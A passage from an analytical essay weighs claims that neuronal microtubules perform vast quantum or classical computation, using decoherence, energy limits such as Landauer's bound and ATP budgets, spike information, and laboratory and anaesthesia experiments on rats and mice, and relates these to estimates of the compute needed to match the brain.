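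Orch OR's defenders rejected the criticism in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). The proposal has more structure than a list of possible particles, since each qubit would be a winding chain of dipoles. But a chain is a usable qubit only if its two states can stay in superposition, and its shape doesn't show that they can.

### Cavities, shared light and electron spins

The physicists Nick Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos have worked on a different model since the 1990s. The 2002 reply to Tegmark gives their estimates as 10^-10 to 10^-4 seconds, depending on the assumptions, with 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds for a kink. Even the longest estimate would be too short for a 25-millisecond event, though it would exceed the time that the megahertz version needs. In 2025, they and Andreas Mershin proposed that microtubules act as electromagnetic cavities, which are spaces that trap electromagnetic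 waves so that a wave interacts repeatedly with the same molecules. If the wave and the molecules exchange energy faster than it is lost, they can share a quantum state. The proposal depends on how well a thin wall of protein in salty water can trap a wave.

In *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026) model what happens after one of a tubulin's eight tryptophans absorbs ultraviolet light, or after several of them share the energy. They track where the energy is and how strongly quantum effects link the tryptophans. Most of the quantum coherence disappears within about a nanosecond in a state that emits light quickly, but it lasts for the full 80-nanosecond simulation in a state that emits light slowly. Random variations in the structure and energy of larger networks reduce transfer over long distances.

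These simulations include only losses from light emission. In a cell, vibrations of the protein and movement of the surrounding water could destroy the coherence sooner. Eighty nanoseconds is within the range that the megahertz version requires, but it is about 300,000 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. An electron excited by ultraviolet light also differs from the superposed masses in Orch OR. Gassab and colleagues do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet excitations.

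Their model is also easy to run on an ordinary computer. Describing a single excitation shared by eight tryptophans takes only eight weights, one for each tryptophan it could be on, and a network of 100,000 would need 100,000. The exponential growth that makes large quantum computers hard to simulate appears when many excitations interact. A long-lived shared excitation is therefore not evidence for an enormous estimate of brain compute.

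*Consciousness and spintronic coherence in microtubules*, a 2025 article, considers electron spins instead. It compares the appearance of coherence to Bose–Einstein condensation, in which many atoms enter the same quantum state when a gas becomes cold enough. A microtubule stays at body temperature, so something other than cooling would have to trigger the change.

### What a computation needs besides time

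Quantum states can last a long time without computing anything. During an MRI scan, the spins of hydrogen nuclei in brain tissue can stay in phase for longer than 25 milliseconds. The scanner uses the signal from these nuclei to make an image, but the nuclei aren't carrying out a quantum algorithm.

A quantum computation must start in a known state and go through a sequence of controlled operations, some of which must change one qubit in a way that depends on another. The number of possible steps depends on how fast the operations are and how long the state lasts. At Hameroff and Penrose's rate of ten million switches a second, 25 milliseconds would allow 250,000 successive steps and 10^-4 seconds would allow 1,000. A state that lasted 10^-13 seconds would end long before the first step was complete.

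Reimers and colleagues say that any version of Orch OR needs an exact description of the qubit's states, a mechanism that entangles the qubits and determines how they are measured, and a way to keep them coherent for long enough. Nobody can calculate a decoherence time without the description of the states, because the calculation depends on what is in superposition.

Engineers can use error correction to make a quantum computation last longer than its individual qubits. They spread the information from one qubit over several, then repeatedly check for errors without measuring the information itself. The operations must already be accurate, or the checks will add more errors than they remove. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski suggest that microtubules could compute along their columns and correct errors along spiral paths around the tube. They point out that the numbers of rows in the left-handed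 and right-handed spirals are neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two), an arrangement Penrose thought might be ideal for error correction. Even with a suitable pattern, something in the cell would have to detect the errors and reverse them, and Hagan and his colleagues don't identify it in their reply.

Finally, the result of the computation has to affect the neuron. Tegmark argues that a well-isolated quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, which decohere constantly. This wouldn't matter to a computation that had already finished, and the defenders propose that the gel dissolves only then. But anything the neuron stores or acts on afterwards must be in classical form.

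Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that decisions need classical information for a more basic reason. McQueen is the philosopher who defended Penrose's version of collapse against the Gran Sasso results. They define an agent as something that can model its surroundings, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take a bus, for example, has to use the same information about the weather and the timetable to imagine both journeys. This requires copying the information, and quantum mechanics rules out a machine that can copy any unknown state.

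A machine that could copy state A and state B would still fail to copy a superposition of the two, because quantum mechanics acts on each part of a superposition separately. The machine would produce a superposition of "two As" and "two Bs". Two true copies would be two independent superpositions, which also include the combinations "A and B" and "B and A".

An agent could take a quantum state from its surroundings instead of copying it, but the surroundings would then no longer be in that state, so the agent's model of them would be out of date. Imperfect copies are possible, but Adlam and colleagues find them too inaccurate or too limited in scope. They also show that a purely quantum agent could not compare the simulated outcomes and reliably choose the best action, even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies.

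The argument applies only to systems without decoherence or collapse. Orch OR includes collapse, and its neurons send ordinary signals, so the argument does not refute it. But if classical parts of the brain have to build the model, store the copies and choose the action, Orch OR's defenders need to explain what the quantum computation adds.

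## Limits from energy, nerve signals and brain anatomy

Decoherence is a problem only for the quantum version of the microtubule proposals. The totals of 10^27 and 10^28 operations per second come from counting ordinary switches, which need no superposition. But a switch gives off heat when it discards information, and a human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

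Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. The result no longer shows whether it held 0 or 1, so the number of possible states inside the cell has halved. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible microscopic arrangements can't shrink overall. It has to grow somewhere else, which happens when the machine releases heat into its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

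E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The product kT is a measure of the energy of random thermal motion. The brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, which are at about 310 kelvin (37 °C), so:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts / 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

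Estimates of the brain's power use range from 10 to 20 watts. Perhaps 40% of that is used for upkeep, such as making proteins, so somewhat less is available for computation.

If each of Tuszynski's 10^28 operations per second erased one bit, the brain would give off at least 30 megawatts, 1.5 million times its actual power. That would heat it to boiling point in about a hundredth of a second. Hameroff's 10^27 operations per second would produce 3 megawatts and heat the brain to boiling point in about a tenth of a second.

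### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit to look for an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and produces one, so with 8-bit numbers it turns 16 bits into 8 and erases at least 8 bits. A 20-watt computer at body temperature could therefore perform at most about 10^21 of these FLOPs per second. Existing digital multipliers also discard intermediate results. The most efficient design Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

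The brain doesn't perform FLOPs, so Carlsmith must also assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever matters about that operation. These assumptions imply that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's task performance. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching it requires more than this, and he gives a probability below 10% that it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

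He doesn't consider the bound airtight, because the number of bits a computation erases is a poor measure of its difficulty. Factoring a product of two primes, for instance, can take an enormous number of FLOPs but need not erase any bits, since each product has only one such pair of factors. In his bridge analogy, erased bits are like mortar. The amount of mortar in the old bridge limits how many bricks it can contain, but if the bridge is made of steel, you can't infer much from the mortar about how many bricks it would take to replace it.

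Several, but not all, of the experts he consulted about this method still thought that matching the brain would probably take less than one FLOP for each bit it erases. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception throws away a lot of information. Trillions of photons from a flying rock reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that if evolution had access to operations that erase nothing, brains might have relied on them from the start.

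Carlsmith finds measurements of the brain's hardware more convincing. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and one study estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 kT per bit, all far above Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. He admits that this argument hardly depends on Landauer's limit. It also concerns spikes and synapses, so someone who believes that most of the computing happens in microtubules could accept every measurement without changing their view. The energy available to molecules inside the cell is a more direct test of that view.

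### The cell's energy supply

Cells power most of their work by splitting a molecule called ATP, and each split releases about 25 kT, or 10^-19 joules. At 20 watts, the brain could split at most 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Scaling a 2003 estimate of the cortex's ATP consumption up to the entire brain gives 1.3 × 10^20 a second.

| Energy per operation | Operations per second on 20 watts | Power for 10^27 per second | Power for 10^28 per second |
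|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 3 × 10^-21 joules | 7 × 10^21 | 3 megawatts | 30 megawatts |
| One ATP, 10^-19 joules | 2 × 10^20 | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |

Hameroff and Penrose's figures imply that the brain contains 10^20 tubulins, each of which is supposed to switch ten million times a second. If the brain used all its energy to power them, each tubulin would get two ATP molecules a second, so one ATP would have to power five million switches.

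GTP, a molecule similar to ATP that releases about as much energy, can't power repeated switching in a long-lasting microtubule. Tubulin normally splits GTP only once, around the time it joins a microtubule, and the spent molecule stays in place until the tubulin leaves.

Some cell machinery is far more energy-efficient than a spike. Carlsmith cites a 2017 calculation that adding an amino acid to a growing protein comes within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit. But even perfect efficiency would allow only 36 erasures per ATP, too few to reach the microtubule totals. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATPs to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the brain below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

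### Operations that erase nothing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computation can avoid. Adding 3 and 5 to get 8 loses information, because 2 and 6 also add up to 8. A machine that keeps the 3 along with the 8 can recover the 5. Any computation can be built from reversible steps. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to return its working memory to its initial state without erasing information. This takes fairly modest extra time and memory. Quantum operations are also reversible until a measurement or collapse.

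Other physical limits on reversible operations are too high to narrow estimates of brain compute. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but at that speed its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

A brain performing 10^28 reversible operations a second on 20 watts could lose no more than 2 × 10^-27 joules per operation, less than a millionth of kT. Each switch would have to change state almost without friction while water molecules hit it from every side. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, told an interviewer that useful ones would be far more advanced than today's best devices. The main difficulty is that fast operations lose more energy than slow ones, and the microtubule estimates assume fast switching.

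Carlsmith lists features of the brain that make computing with almost no energy loss unlikely, including its warmth, its noise and the size of its components. A tubulin is small enough that the objection about size doesn't apply, but it is as warm as the rest of the brain. Frank thinks some brain processes might be nearly reversible, though he sees no sign that biology does anything like what reversible-computing engineers are trying to do.

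A reversible computer also has to run backwards to clear its saved results before they fill its memory. In Tuszynski's calculation, every byte in the brain changes each nanosecond, so saving the old contents would take another brain's worth of memory every nanosecond. The senses also keep supplying new information, some of which the brain must eventually overwrite.

Energy limits Orch OR less, because its quantum operations can be reversible and only the results of each collapse need erasing. In the 25-millisecond version, the collapses produce at most 8 × 10^11 bits a second, which the brain could erase using about two billionths of a watt. The megahertz version could produce up to 10^22 bits a second. Erasing them all would take 30 watts, more than the entire brain uses.

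### Changes driven by heat

Molecules also change state without using any of the cell's ATP, because they can take energy from the surrounding heat and give it back. This thermal motion constantly bends proteins and breaks and remakes the weak bonds between water molecules. In the water of a human brain, those bonds rearrange on the order of 10^37 times a second. A tubulin could change shape ten million times a second in the same way.

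The trouble is that at equilibrium each change is as frequent as its reverse, so a computation would wander back and forth. Charles Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, described how a small push could make it drift forwards. Suppose 10^28 steps happen each second in one direction or the other, and each step of net progress costs *x* times kT, where *x* is small. Then:

net steps per second ≈ 10^28 × *x*/2

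power ≈ 10^28 × *x*²/2 × kT

With 20 watts, *x* is about 0.001 and the net progress is about 5 × 10^24 steps a second. This is 700 times the Landauer figure, so the erasure limit is not a strict ceiling on all computation. The rate is still 2,000 times less than 10^28. It also assumes an ideal machine that uses the brain's entire power supply, erases nothing and makes no errors.

In real molecules, thermal motion also flips switches at the wrong moment. A tubulin that made one error per thousand steps, at ten million steps a second, would err about every tenth of a millisecond, and its neighbours would then respond to the wrong state. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so errors would have spread through the pattern before the neuron could act on it.

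Error correction would have to find the wrong switches and reset them. It would also have to erase its record of the errors to reuse the memory, and erasure uses energy. On 20 watts, the brain could make at most one correction for every 1.4 million of the 10^28 switches. To keep errors that rare, a switch would need an energy barrier of about 14 kT between its two states, so that thermal motion seldom flipped it. Lowering the barrier for each intended change and raising it again would have to waste less than a ten-millionth of that energy. Quantum error correction has the same energy requirement for erasure, because it also has to reset the qubits that record the errors.

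Some computations tolerate errors, and brains work well with synapses that often fail to pass on a spike. A group of tubulins could also store one bit by majority, so that a few stray flips wouldn't change it. But if each group of a thousand tubulins acts as one switch, the total falls by a factor of a thousand. Heat can easily cause 10^28 changes a second, but far fewer could be steps in a reliable computation.

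### The few bits that leave a neuron

Hameroff's total of 10^27 operations a second, divided among 10^11 neurons, gives 10^16 for each neuron. Tuszynski assumes 10^10 neurons, so his total of 10^28 gives 10^18 for each. A neuron communicates mainly through spikes, and a spike's information lies mostly in its timing. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, cite evidence that timing each spike to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in a series of spikes. Finer timing is lost because synapses release their chemical messengers unreliably and in varying amounts, and axons add small random delays.

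If a neuron fires once a second and its spikes are timed to the millisecond, each spike can occur at any of 1,000 moments and so carries about 10 bits, the figure Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. If the neuron performed 10^16 operations a second, it would perform 10^15 operations for every bit it sent. The barn owl's hearing system is precise to within microseconds, but even that precision would only double the information in each spike.

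A small output doesn't prove that little computing went into it. A chess program may examine billions of positions to choose one of 30 moves, a choice that carries only about five bits. Microtubules could in principle do something similar, computing exactly when a neuron should fire or which of its synapses to strengthen.

A neuron also receives little information. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second that carries 10 bits, would take in 10^5 bits a second. Microtubules could perform 10^11 operations on each of those bits, but they couldn't use information that never reached the cell. Recognising a face or following a conversation means combining signals spread over many millions of neurons. If each neuron were a supercomputer, the brain would be a network of supercomputers with extremely slow connections, and it would be good mainly at problems that split into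 independent parts.

Neurons also send signals through gap junctions, chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, and weak electric fields. Christiano expected the chemicals and fields to carry less information than axons. Axons also use much of the brain's energy and volume, which would be odd if the brain had a better channel. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that quantum states spread between neurons through gap junctions. This would avoid the limit on spikes, but only if those states survive.

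Carlsmith also argues that if the brain performed the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with such slow connections, evolution would probably have done better to put some of those resources into communication. So even if microtubules did compute on that scale, AI developers might be able to match the brain's performance with less computation by using faster connections.

### Why have a large brain?

Sandberg and Bostrom object that a large brain would seem unnecessary if cells had as much computing capacity as Tuszynski calculates. Applying Hameroff and Penrose's calculation to a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, gives more than 10^21 operations a second. This is over 100,000 times their conventional estimate for the human brain.

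The human brain also uses over 22 times as much energy per kilogram as skeletal muscle, according to an estimate that Carlsmith cites. An animal that could get by with a few thousand very capable neurons would need less food than a rival with billions. Yet human brains grew larger as they evolved, which suggests that more neurons and connections provided something that the microtubules already in each cell did not.

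A proponent could answer that cells use most of this capacity to manage themselves, and that a large brain is needed to link them. That is possible, but then the capacity that helps people perform tasks is much smaller than the total. The objection is weaker against Orch OR, in which each collapse requires tubulins from many neurons.

Other types of cell, including plant cells, also have microtubules, so Litt and colleagues ask whether plants perform quantum computations too. The arrangement of microtubules in dendrites is unusual, so Litt and colleagues go too far when they call the distribution of microtubules in neurons unexceptional. But the arrangement in dendrites could serve transport or cell structure, and nobody has shown that it turns tubulins into switches.

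Litt and colleagues describe how conventional neuroscience explains differences between species. They cite spindle neurons, large cells that seem to help with self-control and recognizing errors, and say that only humans and great apes have them. Researchers have since found these cells in whales and elephants, which somewhat weakens the example. The microtubule theories still lack this kind of explanation, since they don't specify how a person's microtubules differ from a mouse's.

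### The 2006 critiques and Hameroff's reply

In *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, a short article in *Nature*, Koch and Hepp (2006) ask whether neurons have enough computing power for a purely neurobiological explanation of consciousness, or whether there is scope for quantum computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the article for the claim that neurobiology already offers plenty of ways to compute, and that no known phenomenon seems to need more than classical computation. This gives little reason to look for quantum computing in neurons, but can't rule it out.

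Litt and colleagues make a similar case at greater length. One of them, Thagard, had earlier urged researchers to include proteins in models of the mind, so the group was not hostile to molecular explanations in general. They compare quantum accounts of thought to explaining a bird's flight by the bonds between atoms in its feathers. The bonds make the feathers stiff, but the shape and stiffness of the wing are enough to explain how the bird flies.

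They also doubt that a brain would benefit from quantum computing. Nobody has found that brains can factor large numbers quickly, and a quantum method can be slower on small problems. In their example, a method that takes 9,000 × *n*^7 steps for an input of size *n* is slower than one that takes 2^*n* steps until *n* reaches 54. They find it implausible that anything as elaborate as quantum error correction evolved.

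Part of their case relies on Tegmark's decoherence times, which are far shorter than a spike, and they conclude that no process involving spikes can be quantum computation. That doesn't follow, because a brief quantum computation could finish and leave a classical result that later affects a spike. They acknowledge this possibility but consider it biologically implausible, and they don't claim to have proved quantum explanations impossible.

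In his 2007 reply, *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, Hameroff argues that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary computation by neurons and places the quantum part in microtubules inside dendrites. He also questions whether ordinary computation can account for gamma synchrony, in which electrical activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together, typically about 40 times a second. Some researchers consider this synchrony a sign of consciousness.

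If neurons compute both with spikes and inside microtubules, evidence that they compute with spikes doesn't refute Orch OR. But gamma synchrony is weak evidence for the theory. Gap junctions and inhibitory neurons can synchronize cells by ordinary electrical and chemical means, and Carlsmith notes that such synchrony needn't involve complex information processing. A 40 Hz rhythm also isn't evidence for or against tubulins switching millions of times per cycle.

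Hameroff also appeals to single-celled organisms that learn without synapses. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* attributes this ability to their internal skeleton and calls it an insult to neurons to treat them as simple switches. However, when a *Paramecium* bumps into something, calcium flows in through channels in its membrane and makes its cilia reverse. Microtubules in the cilia help move the cell, but the signal to reverse is electrical and chemical.

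Simple learning does not require microtubules either. A cell can stop responding to a harmless touch if each touch causes a chemical change that takes time to fade. The bacterium *E. coli*, which has no microtubules, finds food by comparing the current nutrient concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier, which it stores as chemical changes to its receptors.

An estimate can also include chemical processing inside neurons without reaching 10^27. Carlsmith cites a 2014 estimate by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla that each neuron performs a million chemical computations a second. For 10^11 neurons, that is 10^17 a second. If reproducing each computation took about one FLOP, the total would be at the top of the range that most AI forecasters already use.

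## Experiments on microtubules in the laboratory and under anaesthesia

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. Experimenters can look for evidence by measuring isolated microtubules with and without an anaesthetic, or by giving animals a drug that binds to microtubules and checking whether an anaesthetic then works differently. Biologists have suspected since 1968 that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia. That was long before anyone proposed a quantum role, so a positive result in animals would not by itself favour Orch OR.

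### Electrical resonances

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan measures how single microtubules extracted from brain tissue respond to electrical signals of different frequencies. According to Ma and Wang, the group has reported resonances (frequencies at which the response is unusually strong) in the kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz ranges since 2013. Hameroff and Penrose based the megahertz version of Orch OR on this work.

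Wine glasses, radio tuning circuits and many other objects resonate without holding quantum information. At a resonance of ten megahertz, one cycle takes 10^-7 seconds, but this doesn't show that a superposition lasts that long or exists at all. To show that, experimenters would have to prepare a superposition and detect interference between its parts.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* that the group also studied cultured neurons and found megahertz and gigahertz oscillations that tracked the neurons' spikes more closely than the membrane voltage did. When the group transmitted electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies, the voltage difference between two neighbouring neurons changed. Wiest and Puniani (2025) conclude in *Conscious active inference II* that microtubule resonances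 control when neurons fire and extend across several cells.

Electromagnetic waves can also warm a cell or act on its membrane directly, so a convincing test would repeat the stimulation after dissolving the microtubules. Wiest and Puniani acknowledge that axons still produce spikes after experimenters have hollowed them out. This shows that spikes don't depend on microtubules, although it is possible, as Wiest and Puniani argue, that the contents influence firing in an intact cell. Ma and Wang consider the neuron experiments important and say that independent laboratories still need to check whether they can reproduce the results.

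In 2018, Cantero and colleagues, a group separate from Bandyopadhyay's, reported that bundles of brain microtubules produce electrical oscillations when held at a steady voltage. These oscillations run at a few tens of cycles a second, far too slow to confirm Bandyopadhyay's high-frequency resonances. They are close to the 40-cycle-a-second brain rhythm that Orch OR tries to explain, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The current consists of ions moving through and around the bundle, which doesn't require quantum superposition.

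### How far energy travels between tryptophans

Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, used ultraviolet light to measure how far energy can travel along a microtubule. A tryptophan that absorbs the light stays excited for a few nanoseconds, then may emit light or pass the energy to a neighbouring amino acid. The team attached a dye to some of the tubulins to capture this energy. If the energy never moved, only tryptophans right next to the dye would lose energy to it. The farther the energy travels, the more tryptophans lose energy to the dye, and the sooner their glow fades.

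The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres in assembled microtubules, compared with 4 nanometres in separate tubulins. A tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so some of the energy could cross into the next one. In chlorophyll, which evolved to transfer energy, the distance is 20 to 80 nanometres. At the diffusion rate Kalra and colleagues calculated, energy takes about 3.5 nanoseconds to travel 6.6 nanometres, and Orch OR's 25 milliseconds is seven million times longer than that.

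The distance was surprising because the standard theory of energy hopping predicted at most 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang think the gap points to quantum coherence, in which the energy spreads over several tryptophans at once instead of hopping from one to the next. Kalra and colleagues offer the more modest explanation that the standard theory fails when two amino acids are very close. It treats each one as a small dipole, but at that range their electron clouds can overlap, which makes hopping easier. The experiment measured how far the energy went and did not test for interference, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

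The team then added anaesthetics. Etomidate reduced the distance the energy travelled to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane to 5.8, decreases of about 15% and 12%. The energy still travelled farther than in separate tubulins. Simulations suggested that both drugs bind weakly at 16 places on tubulin, with no clear preference for any of them. Kalra and colleagues think the drugs change how strongly the surrounding material weakens the electric forces between amino acids.

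The evidence would be more persuasive if stronger anaesthetics had larger effects. Etomidate causes unconsciousness at roughly a hundredth of the concentration that isoflurane requires, yet the two drugs had similar effects when the team tested them at the same concentration. According to Ma and Wang, only a computer model has so far shown a match between an anaesthetic's potency and its effect on tubulin's optical behaviour. Kalra's co-authors include Hameroff, Penrose and Tuszynski, but their paper says living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to harvest light.

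### Superradiance

An excited tryptophan acts like a tiny antenna. Two antennas transmitting in step produce twice the field of one, and because power is proportional to the square of the field, they radiate four times the power. Similarly, *N* molecules sharing the energy of one photon can emit it up to *N* times as fast as a single molecule if they are much closer together than the wavelength of the light and all point the same way. This is called superradiance. If the molecules are out of step, their fields cancel and they emit the energy more slowly than a single molecule would, in what are called subradiant states.

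Microtubules are well suited to this because they are much narrower than the wavelength of the ultraviolet light involved, which is about 280 nanometres. A stretch of microtubule one wavelength long contains about 3,600 tryptophans, but they point in different directions, so the increase in speed is much smaller than 3,600-fold.

In Babcock and colleagues' 2024 experiment at room temperature, assembling tubulins into microtubules raised the share of absorbed ultraviolet light that they emitted from 6.8% to 17.6%. This share is called the quantum yield, and it reflects a competition between emitting light and losing the energy as heat:

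quantum yield = emission rate / (emission rate + loss rate)

If assembly left the loss rate unchanged, the emission rate must have roughly tripled. But assembly could also raise the yield without any superradiance by reducing the losses, for example by shielding tryptophans from water or changing which parts of the protein touch them.

Measuring how long the glow lasts would help distinguish between these possibilities. The glow would fade about 12% sooner if emission tripled and the losses stayed the same, but would last about 2.6 times as long if the losses fell and emission stayed the same. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes repeating the experiment with isoflurane, propofol and xenon and measuring how long the glow lasts with each. It also proposes replacing individual tryptophans with other amino acids, which should weaken the effect if the tryptophans emit together.

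Wiest and Puniani call the 2024 experiment decisive evidence that microtubules support collective quantum effects at room temperature. If superradiance explains the higher yield, it is reasonable to say that many tryptophans share an excitation. But when only one photon is involved, the equations for superradiance also describe a set of ordinary classical antennas.

Superradiance also makes it harder to store information, because the excitation escapes sooner. Subradiant states lasted longer in simulations by Gassab and colleagues, but the 2024 experiment detected emitted light, so it provides little evidence about states that hardly emit.

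It is also unclear what would excite the tryptophans in a living brain, since little ultraviolet light gets through the skull, though Gassab and colleagues mention chemical reactions with oxygen as a possibility. Wiest and Puniani suggest that axons could guide light between neurons and entangle their microtubules, but the comparison of quantum yields did not involve neurons.

### Light that comes out late

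In 2022, Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida, working with Tuszynski, shone blue light on tubulin and microtubules and found that they kept emitting light for some time afterwards, an effect called delayed luminescence. The delays reached a substantial fraction of a second, far longer than the nanoseconds over which tryptophan normally glows, and anaesthetics shortened them. Delays this long are interesting for Orch OR, which needs qubits to last 25 milliseconds, but storing energy for that long doesn't show that microtubules can hold a qubit.

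Proteins can trap energy from light and release it gradually, much as glow-in-the-dark paint can glow for hours after the lamp goes off. In both, light lifts electrons into states from which they can't easily return. An electron in a protein can enter a "triplet" state, which emits light slowly because the electron's spin must flip first, or it can move away from its original molecule and take time to return.

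A qubit has to preserve its phase as well as its energy. The phase determines how the two parts of the qubit's superposition will interfere when they recombine, and the surroundings can scramble it while leaving the energy in place. Physicists therefore measure both the time it takes to lose the energy, called T1, and the time it takes to lose the phase, called T2. T2 can't be more than twice T1, but it can be millions of times shorter. Delayed luminescence provides information about T1, but a quantum computation depends on T2.

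Experimenters usually measure T2 by sending in two or more timed pulses and looking for interference in the response. If anaesthetics also shortened T2, that would be much more relevant to Orch OR than a change in the glow. It would still not show that tubulins can exchange quantum information in a controlled way, which a computation also requires.

### Rats given a microtubule drug

According to Ma and Wang, one prediction of Orch OR is that drugs that stabilise microtubules should delay or weaken the effects of anaesthetics. Khan and colleagues, from neuroscientist Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College, tested this with epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain and makes microtubules less likely to disassemble.

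The experiment used eight male rats. In each session, the experimenters placed a rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it could no longer turn over within 30 seconds of being laid on its back. Researchers commonly use this reflex as a stand-in for consciousness in rodents. Each rat had three to six sessions before it received epothilone and eight to eleven afterwards. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained epothilone.

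After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight rats were slower. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 1.9, which means that the average delay was 1.9 times the typical variation between rats. This is large by the usual standards. When Khan and colleagues removed eight outlying measurements, all from sessions after the drug, the confidence interval was 13 to 43 seconds. Cohen's *d* rose to 5.4 even though the delay was shorter, because the remaining data varied much less.

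The experiment's weakness is the order of the sessions. Every rat had its control sessions before its drug sessions, so anything that changed over time could look like an effect of the drug. Blinding the people who did the timing doesn't solve this problem. Rats can develop tolerance to isoflurane, and the sessions were also closer together after the drug, at one every two days instead of about one every three.

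To estimate how much tolerance could have contributed, Khan and colleagues compared sessions two days apart during the control period. The rats slowed by an average of 2.5 seconds a day, which would add 40 seconds over 16 days. They argue that this is too little to explain the 69-second delay, but it is more than half of that delay and close to the top of the 13-to-43-second range without the outliers. The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 10.5 seconds a day to an increase of 14.5, which would add 232 seconds over 16 days.

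Four comparison rats that never received epothilone also gave reason to suspect tolerance. By the end of about 70 days of sessions, they too took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex than at the start. After a 41-day break, their time to lose it rose by 4.5 seconds a day in sessions a little under three days apart, the same rate as in the epothilone rats after their injection. But when Khan and colleagues looked only at sessions two days apart, the comparison group's times fell, and the main group had no clear upward trend before the drug. The evidence on tolerance is mixed, and eight rats given a dummy injection on the same schedule would have been a better control.

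Khan and colleagues say their study establishes that acting on microtubules is one of the ways isoflurane causes unconsciousness. That claim is too strong, because the drug and the passage of time always changed together in the experiment. Even if the drug did cause the delay, isoflurane need not act on microtubules, just as caffeine can counteract a sedative without acting on the same protein.

### Mice given similar drugs

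Li, You, Martyn and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning mice to receive either a drug or salt water. Each group had 11 or 12 mice, and the treatments lasted two to five weeks. The team then raised the isoflurane concentration from 0.4% to 1.4% in steps of 0.1 percentage points every 15 minutes, and calculated the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex. A lower concentration means the mice were more sensitive.

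| Drug | Effect on microtubules | With the drug | With salt water | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% | 23% lower |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% | 7% higher |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% | 24% lower |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% | 0.97% | 20% higher |

Epothilone D is closely related to the drug in the rat experiment and also enters the brain, but it made the mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of what Orch OR's supporters predicted. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had almost the same effect as epothilone D, so a change in stability can't be the whole explanation. Paclitaxel made the mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, as predicted, but little of the drug reaches the brain.

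At a fixed isoflurane concentration of 1.2%, epothilone D and paclitaxel did not significantly change how quickly the mice lost the reflex. With epothilone D, the trend was towards losing it sooner, again the opposite of the result in rats. Mice on vinblastine lost the reflex sooner and also recovered it sooner. If they had just been more sensitive to isoflurane, they should have taken longer to recover.

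These differences do not prove the rat result wrong. The mice received epothilone D every day for two weeks, while most of the rats received a single smaller dose of epothilone B. The mouse study also had a flawed control, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the salt water lacked the solvents in some of the drug injections. The four epothilone mice whose blood the team tested had higher carbon dioxide levels and slightly more acidic blood than the mice given salt water. Slower breathing could cause both changes, which makes it harder to attribute the result to microtubules in neurons.

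Later papers describe the mouse study more favourably than its results justify. Ma and Wang say that it "broadly replicated" the rat finding, and Wiest and Puniani say that it "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. Wiest and Puniani's claim is defensible, because the drugs did change the mice's sensitivity. But an interaction in either direction is a much weaker prediction than a delay, and morphine, which Li and colleagues do not regard as a drug aimed at microtubules, also interacts with isoflurane.

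### Patients who take microtubule drugs

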